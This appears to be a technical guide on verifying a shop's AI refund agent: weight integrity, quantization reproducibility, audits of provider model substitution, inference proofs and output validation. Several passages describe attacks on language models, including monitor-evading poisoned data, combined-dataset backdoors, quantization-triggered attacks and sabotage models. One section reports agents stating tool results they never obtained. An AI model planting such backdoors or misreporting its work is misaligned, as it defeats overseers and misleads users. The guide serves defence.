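Checking the weights on the GPU also removes a small gap in the usual method, where an attacker might change the weights after one processor checks them and while it copies them to another. *Scalable GPU-Based Integrity Verification for Large Machine Learning Models* (Spoczynski and Melara, 2025) proposes this approach, and proposes having the hardware attest that the check ran. The faster GPU check works on current hardware, but the attestation depends on a future Intel technology.

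Finally, the file format affects how safe the weights are to load. Pickle, an older Python format, can run code when a file is loaded, and CoSAI gives a ban on pickle files as an example of a sensible deployment rule. NVIDIA's *Industry Leaders Unite in Open Secure AI Alliance* notes that Safetensors, a format from Hugging Face, stores the weights without allowing this. Safetensors makes the file safer to open but doesn't change what the model has learned.

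### Why quantization breaks the link

At 16 bits per weight, the shop's model takes up 14 GB. A version quantized to 4 bits needs only about 4 GB and runs on a much cheaper machine, so many people download one of those instead, often from someone other than the original publisher. Quantizing produces a different weight file, so the original publisher's signature doesn't apply to it.

The person who quantized the model can sign the new file, but could sign a tampered one just as easily. To connect the new file to the signed weights, somebody has to repeat the quantization and get exactly the same bytes. Liu and Tsai (2026), in *What You Sign Is Not What You Run*, a study from October, tested how often that is possible. They describe the process as

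*Q = T(W, θ, C, M, E)*

where *Q* is the quantized file and *T* is the quantization. The inputs are:

- *W*, the full-precision weights
- *θ*, the recipe, which sets the precision for each part of the model
- *C*, a calibration file that records which weights matter most, based on running the model over sample text
- *M*, the tokenizer, chat template and other data in the file
- *E*, the environment, including the version of the quantization program, the compiler that built it and the type of processor

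The environment is the surprising one, since the same recipe applied to the same weights might be expected to give the same file. The common 4-bit formats store weights in small blocks. Each block has a scale and a whole-number code for every weight, so that roughly

weight = scale × code.

With a scale of 0.1, a weight of 0.31 gets the code 3, which is later decoded as 0.3. The program picks the scale with the smallest error across the block, and tiny rounding differences can change which scale that is.

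Some processors calculate *a × b + c* in one step and round once, while others round after the multiplication and again after the addition. Suppose a processor keeps three digits and has to calculate 1.11 × 1.11 − 1.23:

- If it rounds twice, 1.2321 becomes 1.23 and the answer is 0.
- If it rounds once, the answer is 0.0021.

A different scale changes the codes, which changes the file's digest. Liu and Tsai quantized one model with default settings on two common types of machine, and three of the four formats they tried produced different files.

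A single compiler setting turns off the one-step calculation, and all four formats matched when it was turned off. The model's perplexity, a measure of how badly it predicts text, hardly changed, going from 10.744 to 10.750. But llama.cpp, the program most people use for these files, doesn't turn off the calculation by default, and a proposal to change that was still open in September 2026.

### What 198 popular repositories recorded

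Liu and Tsai took the 200 most downloaded repositories on Hugging Face that use GGUF, the file format of llama.cpp. Two contained no GGUF weights, which left 198 from 61 publishers. They chose one file from each, usually a 4-bit version, and read the information at its start instead of downloading the whole file. A repository passed only if an outsider could find all of the following:

1. the full-precision weights
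2. the version of the quantization program
3. the calibration file, if the publisher had used one
4. the build environment

None of the 198 repositories passed. For 148 of them, the weights and any calibration file seemed to be available, and only the record of the program and its environment was missing. That count is generous because it includes repositories whose base model is public. Only 111 also held their own full-precision weights.

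GGUF has no field for the build environment, so no file could have passed based only on the information it contained. The researchers therefore searched the model cards, which are publishers' descriptions of their models. Nineteen cards listed the llama.cpp release. One listed some of the build settings, but none listed the compiler, the processor type or the rounding setting.

The result of 0 out of 198 measures what publishers disclose, not whether anyone can rebuild the files. Someone willing to guess the build environment could rebuild at least three of them, and perhaps many more, since Liu and Tsai attempted only a few.

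They tried to rebuild a 4-bit file and an 8-bit file from each of four repositories in the sample, all for Qwen models and from one publisher that discloses more than most. Using only the model cards and the published inputs, they reproduced one of the eight files.

They then added two details missing from the cards, the rounding setting and the exact recipe. The recipe was needed because the label "Q4_K_M" on a 4-bit file doesn't specify which parts of the model the publisher kept at higher precision. With both details, they rebuilt seven of the eight files on x86 processors, the type in most PCs and servers. On those processors, the default rounding was already right for the newer files, so only the recipe had been missing for them. The recipe can be read from the finished file, but the standard settings don't reproduce it.

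On Arm processors, five of the eight files matched. Two others differed only in how they stored blocks of zeros, which changes the digest but has no effect on the model. The eighth did not match on either type of processor. It was made with an older llama.cpp release that adapts to the machine it is built on, and none of the six configurations tested produced the same file.

Seven out of eight is therefore good evidence that exact rebuilding works for recent files when the publisher discloses enough, but it isn't an estimate for all 198.

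Liu and Tsai also tried to recreate a calibration file from the same sample text, but none of its 186 entries matched the original exactly. The entries typically differed by about 0.006%, yet using the new file changed 141 of the model's 335 tensors, the tables that hold its weights. A publisher therefore has to release the original calibration file and include its digest in a signed record.

### Why a near match is not enough

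If untampered rebuilds differ slightly, a shop that accepts small differences might also accept tampered weights. Liu and Tsai tested this by tampering with a model of 1.5 billion weights. Their statistical test caught large numbers of random changes, but about two million small changes could still pass as ordinary rounding differences if the build environment was unknown.

A deliberate attack needs to change far fewer numbers. Slightly adjusting the numbers for a single token made the model complete "the opposite of hot is" with "hot", and the test didn't detect the change. The attack worked on two of the three prompts tried, so adjusting one token's numbers doesn't always work. But the shop's model has to answer in one word, and changing "no" to "yes" would be enough to make it pay a false claim.

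Rebuilding only a random sample of the file doesn't help much either. If an attacker has altered *m* of its *N* blocks, the chance that a sample of *k* blocks includes at least one of them is about

*1 − e^(−km/N)*.

The shop's model has about 27 million blocks of 256 weights. If 100 of them are bad, the shop would have to rebuild about 810,000 blocks to have a 95% chance of finding at least one of them. If only one is bad, it would have to rebuild 95% of the file for the same chance, so it might as well rebuild all of it.

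The shop can avoid most of this by quantizing the model itself, so that it doesn't have to reproduce a stranger's build. It downloads the signed 16-bit weights, checks the signature, runs a fixed version of llama.cpp and adds the digest of the result to its own manifest. This is a custom control, since the shop has to connect the steps and keep the record. If the publisher offers its own signed 4-bit version, the shop can use that instead, but it then relies on the publisher to have quantized the model honestly.

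### What training provenance would require

Quantizing a small model takes one machine and a few inputs. Training involves far more data and decisions, so an outsider usually can't repeat it, but the publisher can still provide a record of it.

*Cryptographic Attestation for AI Model Lifecycle* (Sharif, 2026) proposes a format for such records. The publisher computes a digest of each training document, then a digest of each pair of digests, and repeats the pairing until only one digest is left, called the root. Changing any document would change the root, so the publisher can sign the root to commit to the whole collection. A second signed statement covers the weights and includes the digest of the first statement. If someone quantizes the model, a third statement links the new file to the original weights.

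The publisher can later prove that a particular document was in the collection without revealing the rest. For the 15 million documents in Sharif's example, the proof would need about 24 digests, or less than a kilobyte. The publisher can't prove in the same way that a document was absent, which is what a company worried about poisoned data would most want to know.

A more basic limitation is that a publisher could sign a clean list of documents and train on something else. The signatures would all still be valid, because they show only what the publisher claimed. Sharif's example record also has fields for whether all the data are licensed and how many documents a poison screen flagged, but these are the publisher's claims too.

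To check the claim directly, an outsider would have to retrain the model, which requires the data in their original order, the code, the random seeds, matching hardware and enough money. Spoczynski and Melara point out that randomness and hardware-specific optimisations make training harder to reproduce than an ordinary software build. Proof of how a model was trained is therefore an unsolved control in general. A signed record is still useful because it gives investigators a starting point and makes it harder for a publisher caught lying in it to claim a misunderstanding.

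The standards are at an early stage. Sharif's proposal is an individual draft with no formal standing in the IETF, and its second version appeared on 26 August 2026. Another draft submitted to the IETF, dated February 2026, defines fields for the integrity of a model's weights and the origin of its training data.

SLSA's software provenance format has general fields that could hold the calibration file's digest and the build settings, but Liu and Tsai found no requirement to fill them in for quantization. They found the same gap in Sharif's draft, which identifies the quantization program by its digest without recording how to build an equivalent one. The draft also limits the error in each layer, but a small targeted edit like Liu and Tsai's could stay within such limits.

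OMS may eventually cover some of this. In June 2025, Maruseac and colleagues were working with CoSAI on adding details such as training data sources and hardware. In its AI Risk Management Framework, NIST, the US standards agency, asks organisations to document their systems but doesn't define a signed format for training records. Sharif relates the draft to two of the framework's items. As of December 2026, an operator can ask a publisher for a signed account of the training, but there is no finished standard for what it should contain.

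### Clean records and hidden behaviour

Even if the shop received a complete and truthful list of the training data, screening that data for anything harmful wouldn't show that the model is safe.

In *Automated Subtle Emergent Misalignment Research* (Balcells Obeso, Qi et al., 2026), a Claude model wrote training data intended to make a small research model misbehave. Claude could practise against a monitor similar to the ones Anthropic uses to screen such data, and with enough attempts it produced data that passed the monitor and still had the harmful effect. The researchers deliberately gave the attacker an advantage, and the monitor is only one of Anthropic's defences. Even so, a publisher's statement that screening found nothing is weak evidence about the finished model.

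Screening each dataset separately can also miss behavior that a dataset produces only when combined with other data. In *Homeopathic Learning*, Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) trained a model to answer in German when a prompt contained the name Michael. They started with 5,000 lists of numbers, which contained no German. A model instructed to speak German had written them in response to requests that included the name. A second model trained only on these lists never answered in German. After the researchers added 100,000 similar lists from ordinary requests without the name, it answered in German to 72% of prompts that mentioned Michael and none that didn't.

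Their explanation is that the name and the task always appeared together in the first dataset, so training tended to connect the odd behaviour to the task. The clean examples had the same task without the name, which left the name as the best predictor of that behaviour.

An auditor who tested the first dataset by training a model on it would have found nothing wrong, and the second dataset was harmless. The backdoor appeared only when the two were combined. The same pattern appeared with harmful behaviour, but the effect was smaller, with misaligned answers rising from 6.7% to 15.7% when the trigger was present. These experiments used models of 4 and 8 billion weights, about the size the shop would run. The effect also needed a suitable trigger, enough poisoned examples and clean data of a similar kind, so mixing two ordinary datasets won't usually produce a backdoor.

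An attacker can also prepare full-precision weights that behave normally until someone quantizes them. The shop would produce the harmful version by following the correct procedure, so an exact rebuild would match it and wouldn't reveal the attack. Sharif cites research in which such attacks succeeded 88.7% of the time, although Liu and Tsai couldn't get published attack code to work in a preliminary test on a small model. The shop should run its tests on the 4-bit model it will use.

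### What scanners can find

Some checks do find hidden behaviour under favourable conditions. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025) compares models' activations, the intermediate numbers they compute while reading, before and after extra training on a narrow subject. Even on the first few tokens of random text, the differences reveal what the extra training was about. An auditor could use this to find out that someone had trained a general model on, say, bank transfers. But the auditor needs the earlier version of the model, and knowing the subject doesn't show what the model will do.

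Auditing a model's behaviour can work even when the auditor doesn't know what to look for. In *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur* (Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues, 2026), a person working with an automated auditor identified all three models trained to sabotage Anthropic and flagged neither of two harmless ones. That is encouraging, but the test covered only five models, and the researchers hadn't trained the saboteurs to hide what they were doing, which a real attacker would do.

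The shop can run a simpler test on past messages whose right answers it knows. If the model handles 1,000 of them without a wrong "yes", the shop can be 95% confident that the error rate on similar messages is below about 0.3%. That figure doesn't cover messages that contain a backdoor's trigger. If none of the 1,000 customers had been called Michael, the test would have missed the German backdoor. Varying the names, languages and layouts of the messages makes the test slightly more likely to catch a backdoor, but the shop can't try every possible trigger.

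No known scanner can rule out hidden behaviour in a set of weights, so the shop should trust the downloaded model no more than it trusts a customer's message. The limits outside the model still apply, so even if a backdoor makes it approve every claim, the shop loses at most €2,000 a day.

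## Check which model a provider is serving

If the shop rents its model instead, it has no weights to check. It sends a customer's message to the provider and gets text back, and the text doesn't prove which model wrote it.

A provider can save money by answering with a smaller model or with a quantized copy of the advertised one. Cai, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Are You Getting What You Pay For?*, note that a provider may also send some requests to a variant with spare capacity when the advertised model is overloaded. Song (2026), in *FlashProve-Next*, adds shorter context windows, cheaper hidden prompts and smaller reasoning budgets to the list of possible changes. *Referential Security as a New Paradigm for AI Evaluations* (2026) notes that most tests check whether one model was swapped for another, which leaves out cases where the provider changes something but considers the model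 the same.

Any of these could change how often the refund agent's model answers "yes" when asked whether an item arrived damaged. The €50 cap and the daily budget would still apply, but within those limits the shop might pay more false claims or refuse refunds to more honest customers.

### A routine for noticing changes

The shop can start with four steps, each of which misses something:

1. **Pin a dated version.** The shop requests a model by its release date, if the provider offers that, so that a new release doesn't replace it automatically. The name doesn't fix the precision, the hidden prompts or the serving software, and the shop can't check that the provider honours it.
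2. **Run a fixed test set on a schedule.** Every week, the shop sends the same test it would run on a downloaded model, 1,000 past messages with known answers. A provider could recognise repeated messages and send only those to the proper model, so the shop should scatter them among ordinary requests and regularly replace some.
3. **Compare the answers with a baseline.** The same input can give different outputs, so the shop runs the set several times at the start to learn the normal variation. It then compares individual answers as well as the total, because a new model could fix 20 old errors and make 20 new ones.
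4. **Require notice by contract.** The contract should list changes to weights, precision, hidden prompts, default settings and routing, since a promise about "the model" may not cover them. It gives the shop a remedy if it discovers a breach, but doesn't help it discover one.

Small changes are hard to find this way. In tests by Cai and colleagues, Llama 3 70B scored 78.2% on MMLU, a broad knowledge test, and an 8-bit version scored 77.8%. Partial substitution is harder still. Suppose the right model gets 20 of the shop's 1,000 messages wrong and a cheaper one gets 50 wrong. If the provider sends a tenth of requests to the cheaper model, the shop should expect

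0.9 × 20 + 0.1 × 50 = 23 errors.

If normal runs already differ by four or five errors, nobody will notice.

Asking the model what it is doesn't help much either. Cai and colleagues found that models correctly stated their size or precision less than 5% of the time, and that a hidden prompt could often make other models claim to be Llama.

### Counting surprising replies

The wording of a reply gives more evidence of which model wrote it than whether the answer is correct. *API-TAIL* (2026), published in October by researchers at TokenRhythm Technologies, describes a test that uses the wording. The auditor runs a copy of the claimed model and computes the probability it assigns to each token in the provider's reply. Text from another model tends to contain more tokens with a low probability under the claimed model.

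Honest providers complicate this check because they use different temperatures, hidden prompts and penalties for repeating words, often without documenting them. Those settings tend to shift all the replies together, while occasionally substituting another model produces a few outliers. The test therefore removes the common shift before counting outliers.

First, the auditor gives each reply a score:

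*z(T)* = Σ(*sₜ* − *Hₜ*) / √(Σ*σₜ²*)

The sums run over every token position *t* in the reply. The symbols are:

- *T*, the temperature at which the auditor evaluates the claimed model
- *sₜ*, the surprise of the token that appeared, which is minus the logarithm of its probability
- *Hₜ*, the average surprise the model would produce at that position
- *σₜ²*, the variance of that surprise

So *z* is the number of standard deviations by which a reply's total surprise exceeds the total expected for the model's own text. For example, a reply with a total surprise of 34, an expected total of 20 and a total variance of 16 has *z* = (34 − 20)/4 = 3.5.

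Next, the auditor tries every temperature from 0.30 to 1.80 in steps of 0.01 and keeps the one that brings the batch's total score closest to zero. It then counts the replies that still score above 3.

To set a threshold for atypical replies, the auditor runs its own copy of the model under 16 to 19 honest configurations and simulates 2,000 audits of each. For each configuration, it finds the count that 95% of the audits don't exceed, then uses the highest of these counts as the threshold. For short replies from one of the tested models, the threshold was 7 out of 200, so an eighth atypical reply triggered an alert.

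### What the audit caught

The audit was tested on 26 honest endpoints (addresses where a provider serves the model it advertises) for two open-weight models, Qwen3.8-27B and Gemma-4-31B-it. With 200 requests per audit, the false-alarm rate was at most 6.9% on any endpoint and below 1% on 23 of them. Each audit cost less than $0.16 in fees and took two to eight minutes on one GPU.

A customer who audits every month should still expect some false alarms. At the worst endpoint's rate, the chance of at least one in a year is

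1 − (1 − 0.069)¹² ≈ 58%,

if the audits are independent. An alarm is therefore a reason to repeat the audit, not grounds for accusing the provider.

To measure detection, the researchers simulated audits in which some replies came from a cheaper substitute model. They tested 16 combinations of substitute model and reply length (short or long). When 10% of replies came from the substitute, the audit detected it at least 69% of the time in 13 of the 16 combinations.

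The other three all involved Qwen3.6-27B, the release before the claimed model. On short replies, the audit detected it 33% or 42% of the time, depending on who served it. On long replies from the developer's own platform, the audit never detected it. Even with 400 requests and a quarter of the replies replaced, the detection rate reached only 7%. When another provider served the same release, the audit detected 10% substitution in long replies 69% of the time, so the substitute's settings can matter as much as its weights.

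These are good results for a test that uses only text. However, detection may differ on a real provider's traffic, because the honest share of each mixed batch came from the researchers' own copy of the model under default settings. The honest configurations also include 8-bit weights and, for some tests, 4-bit weights, so a customer who paid for full precision and got less would usually receive no warning.

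Earlier tests have larger gaps:

| Test | What the auditor compares | Limitation |
|---|---|---|
| Text classifier | Writing style | About 98% accurate between different models, but no better than guessing for quantized copies |
| Model equality testing | Tokens in two sets of replies | No better than chance when a fifth of replies came from a quantized copy |
| Rank-based uniformity test | Each reply's rank among local replies | Needs many local replies for every prompt |
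| Log-probabilities | Token probabilities returned by the provider | Many providers return few or none, and values vary with hardware |

*Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (Zhu, Ye and colleagues, 2025) introduced the rank-based test. If the provider runs the claimed model, its reply is equally likely to land anywhere in the ranking, so a cluster of replies at one end suggests a different model. The test beat model equality testing across the paper's experiments. But both tests missed every case of 10% substitution with 200 requests when thresholds were wide enough to cover the honest configurations in *API-TAIL*. The newer test's developers ran that comparison with adapted versions of the older tests, so the results may favor their own method.

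### Why the audit needs the weights

Every symbol in the formula except *T* comes from the claimed model's probabilities for its whole vocabulary. The auditor also needs a copy of the model to set the threshold. A customer of a closed model has neither the full probabilities nor a copy.

Some providers return the 20 most likely tokens at each position, but these are a poor basis for detecting a substituted model. When *API-TAIL* used only these tokens, detection in one test with long replies fell from 69% to 8%, because the improbable tokens that reveal a substitution are usually not among the top 20.

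The customer can collect replies and compare them with later ones. This may reveal a change, but it can't show that the first replies came from the advertised model.

If the developer also sells access directly, a customer who buys through a reseller has a better option, which is to use the developer's replies as the reference. *Contagious Fingerprints* (2026) studied a relay that switches models partway through a conversation, using open models as stand-ins for the claimed one. After eight audited turns, the test detected the switch 35–36% of the time if the relay replaced a quarter of the later turns, 78–79% if it replaced half and always if it replaced all of them. Harmless changes such as a new temperature mostly didn't affect a classifier's score, whereas a likelihood score tested for the exact configuration.

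### Attestation by trusted hardware

If the provider cooperates, a customer can get direct evidence of which model it is serving. Some processors can run a server in encrypted memory that the machine's operator can't read or alter. At launch, the hardware computes a hash of the software it has loaded and signs it with a key that traces back to the manufacturer. The customer checks this signed record, called an attestation, before sending any messages.

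The measurement also has to cover the weights, or the provider could load a different model into approved software. For an open model, the shop can compute the expected digest from the published files. For a closed model, the shop can confirm only that the weights are the same as last week's, unless an outside evaluator has examined them and vouches for their digest.

The shop then relies on the chip makers' keys, firmware and design instead of the provider's word. Physical attacks are a particular concern because the provider being checked may own the machines. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) reports that recent trusted hardware has moved towards low overhead, even when that means less resistance to such attacks.

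The overhead can be low. In *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs*, Asad and Grunseid (2026) measured a throughput loss of 1–3% on well-configured servers, but 30–40% with some standard software settings. Both work for Confidential.ai, and they measured only speed, not whether the protection resists attack. Cai and colleagues found a similar 3% loss on an older H100 GPU handling 64 requests at once, but a 15% loss for a single request.

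Companies can already rent this hardware. *Benchmarking Confidential GPU Inference on NVIDIA H100 under Intel TDX* (2026) mentions Google Cloud's confidential machines with H100s, and *OTRO* (2026) reports that Meta, Microsoft and Google are building production services on such GPUs. A service can use this hardware just to keep customers' data private, so the shop should ask whether the attestation identifies the weights and whether customers can verify it.

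### Repeating the computation

An auditor who has the weights can also rerun a request and compare the results. The TOPLOC method stores compact features of the model's intermediate numbers from the original run, and the auditor checks whether a new run produces similar features. Rerunning one request in 100 adds roughly 1% to the computation.

Song points out that such methods require the weights, the full prompt including any hidden part, and often the random seed. A closed provider won't give these to the shop. It could give them to an independent auditor, but the shop would then have to trust the auditor.

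*Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) proposes that the provider commit to all the intermediate numbers and then reveal a small part for checking. For Llama 2 7B, the commitment took 5.8 milliseconds and the check about 12. The revealed part includes some of the weights, so the method is a poor fit for a closed model.

### Proofs that hide the weights

Unlike an audit, a cryptographic proof of inference can, in principle, show a customer that a specific model produced each reply. The provider publishes a commitment, a short value that fixes the model's weights without revealing them. For each reply, it then proves that a model with those weights produced the text. The proof method turns the computation into equations between polynomials and checks them at random points. Two different low-degree polynomials agree at very few points, so a false result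 almost certainly fails the check.

Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) introduced FlashProve, a prototype of this kind, in November. The prototype worked on Llama 4 Maverick, a model with 400 billion weights. Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic's FlashProve can prove which AI model really answered you*, reports that the only earlier proof for that model took 14.3 hours for 1,000 tokens. FlashProve handles about 110 tokens a second on one H100.

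Two alternatives appeared the same month. *Sable* (Solberg, 2026) proves every token of a reply, including the random choices, but doesn't hide the weights. Song's FlashProve-Next checks random samples of the computation that the provider's normal software performed.

| System | Reported proving cost | Proof size | Time to check | Suits closed weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FlashProve | About 72 to 94 times normal GPU time | 18.8 MB for 1,024 tokens | 17 s | Yes |
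| Sable | 41 to 50 times normal GPU time | 134.8 MiB for 4,096 tokens | 19 s | No |
| FlashProve-Next | 450 s of GPU time on a model with 0.6 billion weights | 8 MiB | Milliseconds | Designed to |

At FlashProve's speed, proving 10,000 requests of 1,024 tokens would keep one H100 busy for about 26 hours, so a day's traffic needs slightly more than one GPU running nonstop. The shop could instead ask for proofs of 100 requests that it picks at random after receiving the replies. If the provider had substituted a tenth of the replies and couldn't prove those, the chance that the sample missed them all would be

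0.9¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.003%.

A Sable proof for a 4,096-token request costs about 6.4 cents. Solberg estimates that around 20,000 such proofs would leak a closed model's weights. If the provider proved every reply, the shop's traffic would reach that number in two days.

Both systems also fall short of proving that a particular model wrote the whole reply. By default, FlashProve checks only the most likely next token, according to Solberg, whose system competes with it. That would be enough for the refund agent's one-word answer at temperature zero, but not for the letter it drafts to the customer. FlashProve-Next checks more of the reply, but at its default settings a provider could skip just under half of the computation, or replace just under half of the tokens, every time. Lowering that tolerance to 10% makes proving take about 6.6 times as much work.

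Another difficulty is that ordinary rounding can vary from run to run, so FlashProve and Sable prove the computations of a version of the model that uses only whole numbers. In Sable, that version's most likely token matched the original model's at 86.3% of positions. A provider would have to serve the whole-number version or accept that some honest replies have no proof.

The proof must also be tied to the right request. In *VRMaaS*, Liao, Xi and colleagues (2026) attached information about the service to an ordinary inference proof, then altered six kinds of detail, such as which request or model the proof belonged to. The proof remained valid every time. Their own proof format rejected the altered versions, and its proofs took 50 to 206 seconds to produce for models of up to 8 billion weights.

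The shop must trust the cryptography, the code that checks the proof, and whoever links the commitment to the advertised model. The FlashProve team proved its protocol's main guarantees in Lean, a program that checks mathematical proofs. But Pogorelec (2026) reports in *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* that the team doesn't promise that the paper, the Lean version and the running code all match. Anthropic describes the work as "intermediate progress", so the shop can't yet count on getting such proofs with a commercial model.

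### What the customer of a closed model can establish

Today the shop can check whether a closed model still handles its test messages about as well as before, and whether a reseller's replies resemble the developer's. It can't tell from the text alone which weights produced the replies, what precision they ran at, or whether a small share of requests went to a different model.

A provider can prove which model it is serving with a custom control, if customers accept the chip makers' assurances. The hardware exists, but the provider has to connect it to the weights and publish something customers can check. Customers can't build this themselves, so the control remains unsolved for those whose provider offers no attestation or proof.

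The shop should therefore decide in advance what to do when a weekly test result falls outside the normal range. It can rerun the test the same day, send all refunds to staff if the result is still outside the range, and ask the provider for an explanation. It should also keep ready a second model that has passed the same test. If an auditor requires proof of which weights produced each decision, the shop should run an open model itself or choose a provider whose attestation covers the weights.

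## Check that an output is right as well as well formed

A refund request might be wrong even if a provider could prove which model wrote it. Software can easily check the request's form. Checking whether it fits the facts and suits the customer is harder, and sometimes the shop has nothing to check it against.

### Six checks on one refund call

For the broken kettle, the model should produce this call:

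```
{"order": "K-104", "amount": 38, "reason": "damaged"}
```

A schema is a formal description of an output's fields, types and permitted values. The shop can start with the schema and work up to the customer's purpose. Each call below passes all the earlier checks and fails the one in its row:

| Check | A call that fails it | What the check needs | Class |
|---|---|---|---|
| Valid syntax | The closing bracket is missing | A parser | Established |
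| Valid schema (fields and types) | `"amount": "all of it"` | A schema | Established |
| Permitted values | `"amount": 380` | A written limit, here €50 | Established |
| Agreement with the order database | `"amount": 48`, but the customer paid €38 | A correct, current record | Custom |
| Support in the sources | The correct call, but the customer wrote only that the kettle came late | A reliable reading of the message | Unsolved |
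| Fit with what the customer wanted | The correct call, but the customer asked for a new kettle, not money | Knowledge of what the customer wants | Unsolved |

In the last two rows, the call is identical to the correct one. Only the customer's message is different, so no check that looks at the call alone can catch the mistake. A call based on a customer's lie about the damage can pass all six checks.

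The fixed procedure described earlier avoids some of these mistakes, because the model never fills in the order number or the amount.

### How constrained decoding works

In constrained decoding, the software removes every token that would break the schema before it picks the next one. After `"amount":`, for example, it keeps only tokens that can start or continue a number. If *A* is the set of allowed tokens and *p(t)* is the model's probability for token *t*, the new probability is

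*p′(t)* = *p(t)* / Σ *p(a)*, summed over every *a* in *A*,

and zero for every token outside *A*. If the model finishes its output, the result must fit the schema, whatever the model would otherwise have written. Constrained decoding is therefore an established control for the first two checks, and for the third if the schema includes the limits.

The runtime should still validate the finished call, because the model may reach its length limit before it completes the call, and a provider may support only some of the rules a schema can contain.

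Constrained decoding can also hide a mistake. Suppose the schema allows only the reasons "damaged" and "missing", and a customer complains that the kettle came late. The model would choose "late" with a probability of 60%, "damaged" with 30% and "missing" with 10%. The software removes "late", so the probability of "damaged" rises to

0.3 / (0.3 + 0.1) = 75%.

With the constraint, the runtime usually receives a valid but false reason, whereas without it the runtime would usually have received an invalid one and rejected it. *Schema-Validated LLM Workflows* (Shapiro, Al-Khatib and colleagues, 2026) cites research in which strict schemas produced more valid outputs but also more outputs that were valid and wrong. The shop should therefore add "other" and "unclear" to the permitted reasons and send those cases to staff.

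### Valid outputs that were still wrong

Shapiro and colleagues ran five business tasks 5,400 times in total, using GPT-4o mini and six ways of connecting the model to a schema. Separate software then compared the outputs with known answers:

| Task | Valid outputs | Flagged as wrong or incomplete | Share flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer a policy question | 609 | 370 | 61% |
| Extract fields from invoices and complaints | 1,194 | 642 | 54% |
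| Route a support request | 551 | 175 | 32% |
| Write a database query | 600 | 94 | 16% |
| Summarise a report | 737 | 9 | 1% |

The last column overstates the number of serious errors. The software flagged any output that scored below 99%, so one wrong field was enough to flag an invoice, and nobody had yet reviewed the flags by hand. The model was small and old by late 2026. The experiment is good evidence that valid outputs can be wrong, but we can't use it to reliably estimate how often a current model's valid outputs are wrong.

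Only 68% of outputs were valid, although structured output was requested in all six setups. One setup produced valid output 39% of the time in the main experiment and 100% of the time in a smaller follow-up, so the results are a poor basis for choosing a software library. They do support having the shop validate each call itself instead of relying on a library's success message.

### What one wrong value does

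An agent's early mistakes can affect everything it does later. Gurram (2026), in *Measuring What Tool-Using LLM Agents Actually Do*, measured this with simulated calendar, weather, medical and retail tools. The simulators always returned the same result for the same request, so software could recompute the right answer. A run counted as correct only if it passed four checks:

correct = *T* ∧ *P* ∧ *S* ∧ *A*

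- *T*: the agent called the required tools
- *P*: the calls used the right arguments
- *S*: any changes left the data in the right state
- *A*: the right results supported every value in the answer

The symbol ∧ means "and". No model or person took part in the scoring.

To see how errors spread, Gurram changed one argument in the agent's first tool call to a wrong but valid value, such as Manchester instead of London. Across 1,085 pairs of runs with seven models, this raised the share of wrong results from 52.4% to 74.5%. In the pairs where the altered run had no validation errors, the share rose from 26.3% to 71.0%. Of the 286 tasks that went from right to wrong, 157 failed because the agent never repeated the call with the correct argument.

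In the shop, the model might look up order K-140 instead of K-104. The lookup succeeds, so nothing warns the agent that it has the wrong order. The authorisation rule blocks the refund if K-140 belongs to someone else, but not if the same customer placed both orders.

The experiment made recovery fairly hard. Gurram changed the argument after the model had written it, so the agent could notice the problem only from the result. The agents also received tool names and descriptions without the schemas, and they used older models such as GPT-4.1 mini and DeepSeek-V3.

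### Results from tools that never ran

Agents sometimes reported a tool's result without running the tool. Depending on the model, this happened in 0% to 42.5% of runs with an altered argument. Gurram's rule for spotting these cases missed about a third of those a model judge found, so the real rates are probably higher.

The runtime caused many of these failures. In 462 of 469 runs where a commercial model made no successful tool call, the model requested an action and gave a final answer in the same output. The runtime accepted the answer and stopped before carrying out the action. One Qwen model called tools in 61% of runs with this runtime, but in 93.5% when it used its built-in format for tool calls. The failure rates therefore depend on both the model and the runtime, and a better runtime could lower them.

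The shop should discard any final answer that comes in the same output as a tool call. It should send "We have refunded €38" only when the refund record is marked complete, and take the amount from that record. The model can write the surrounding apology.

A check for expected words alone would miss this problem. On the same 306 runs, Gemini 2.0 Flash scored 63.4% on such a check and 5.6% on Gurram's check. It had run no tools in 94% of those runs, but its answers mentioned the right city or event.

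### When the facts change before the refund

The fourth check compares the call with the order database, but the order can change between the check and the payment. The refund service already rereads the order when it pays, but it still needs a rule for which changes should stop the refund. The rule should stop the refund if the order has already been refunded by telephone, and let it proceed if the only change is a corrected spelling mistake in the delivery notes.

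In their September study of outdated data, Zheng and colleagues tested guards for this on 16 kinds of operation, such as deleting a file or granting someone access. They deliberately changed the data at the worst moment, just before the action took effect. Without a guard, 45.5% of all actions were unsafe. Three guards stopped every unsafe action covered by the written conditions, but they differed in other ways:

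| What the guard checks | Harmless changes that blocked the action | Unforeseen hazards stopped |
|---|---|---|
| A change counter for the whole database | 100% | 3 of 5 |
| The version number of the record | 80% | 3 of 5 |
| Whether the conditions for the action still hold | 0% | 0 of 5 |

The third guard is the most convenient, but it depends on someone writing down every condition that matters. In one of the unforeseen cases, an approval expired just before the agent used it. The third guard allowed the action because no condition mentioned expiry. The version check stopped it because the record had changed, even though that check had no information about what the change meant.

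For refunds, the shop could use the written conditions and send the case to staff if the record has changed in a field the conditions don't cover. It can exempt harmless fields such as delivery notes. This gives the shop some protection if the written conditions left something out, without stopping a refund for every spelling correction.

The runtime should record the version number when it reads the order. When the model supplied the number instead, 4.9% of decisions led to unsafe actions, because some models wrote a different number from the one they received, and sometimes it happened to match the new version.

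Conditions that involve two tables need more care. Zheng and colleagues had a program check for new references to a file before deleting it. The check worked if the reference was already saved, but failed in all 100 trials where another program was saving one at the same time. Locking the file's record first fixed this, because the programs then had to take turns. If the shop stores refunds separately from orders, the refund service should lock the order before it adds up earlier refunds.

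These were scripted tests on one local database, and the same team wrote the guards and the safety checker. The tests show how each guard fails, but not how often harmless changes would interrupt a real shop.

### When there is no reliable answer to compare with

Even an official answer can be wrong. Gurram found that the stored answer key contradicted the question in 360 of 945 tasks that software could check. Many of the keys contained a second random value instead of the one in the question. Scoring against the uncorrected keys would have lowered the agents' measured accuracy from 46.8% to 27.5%. The shop should check a sample of its order records before it treats every mismatch as the model's error.

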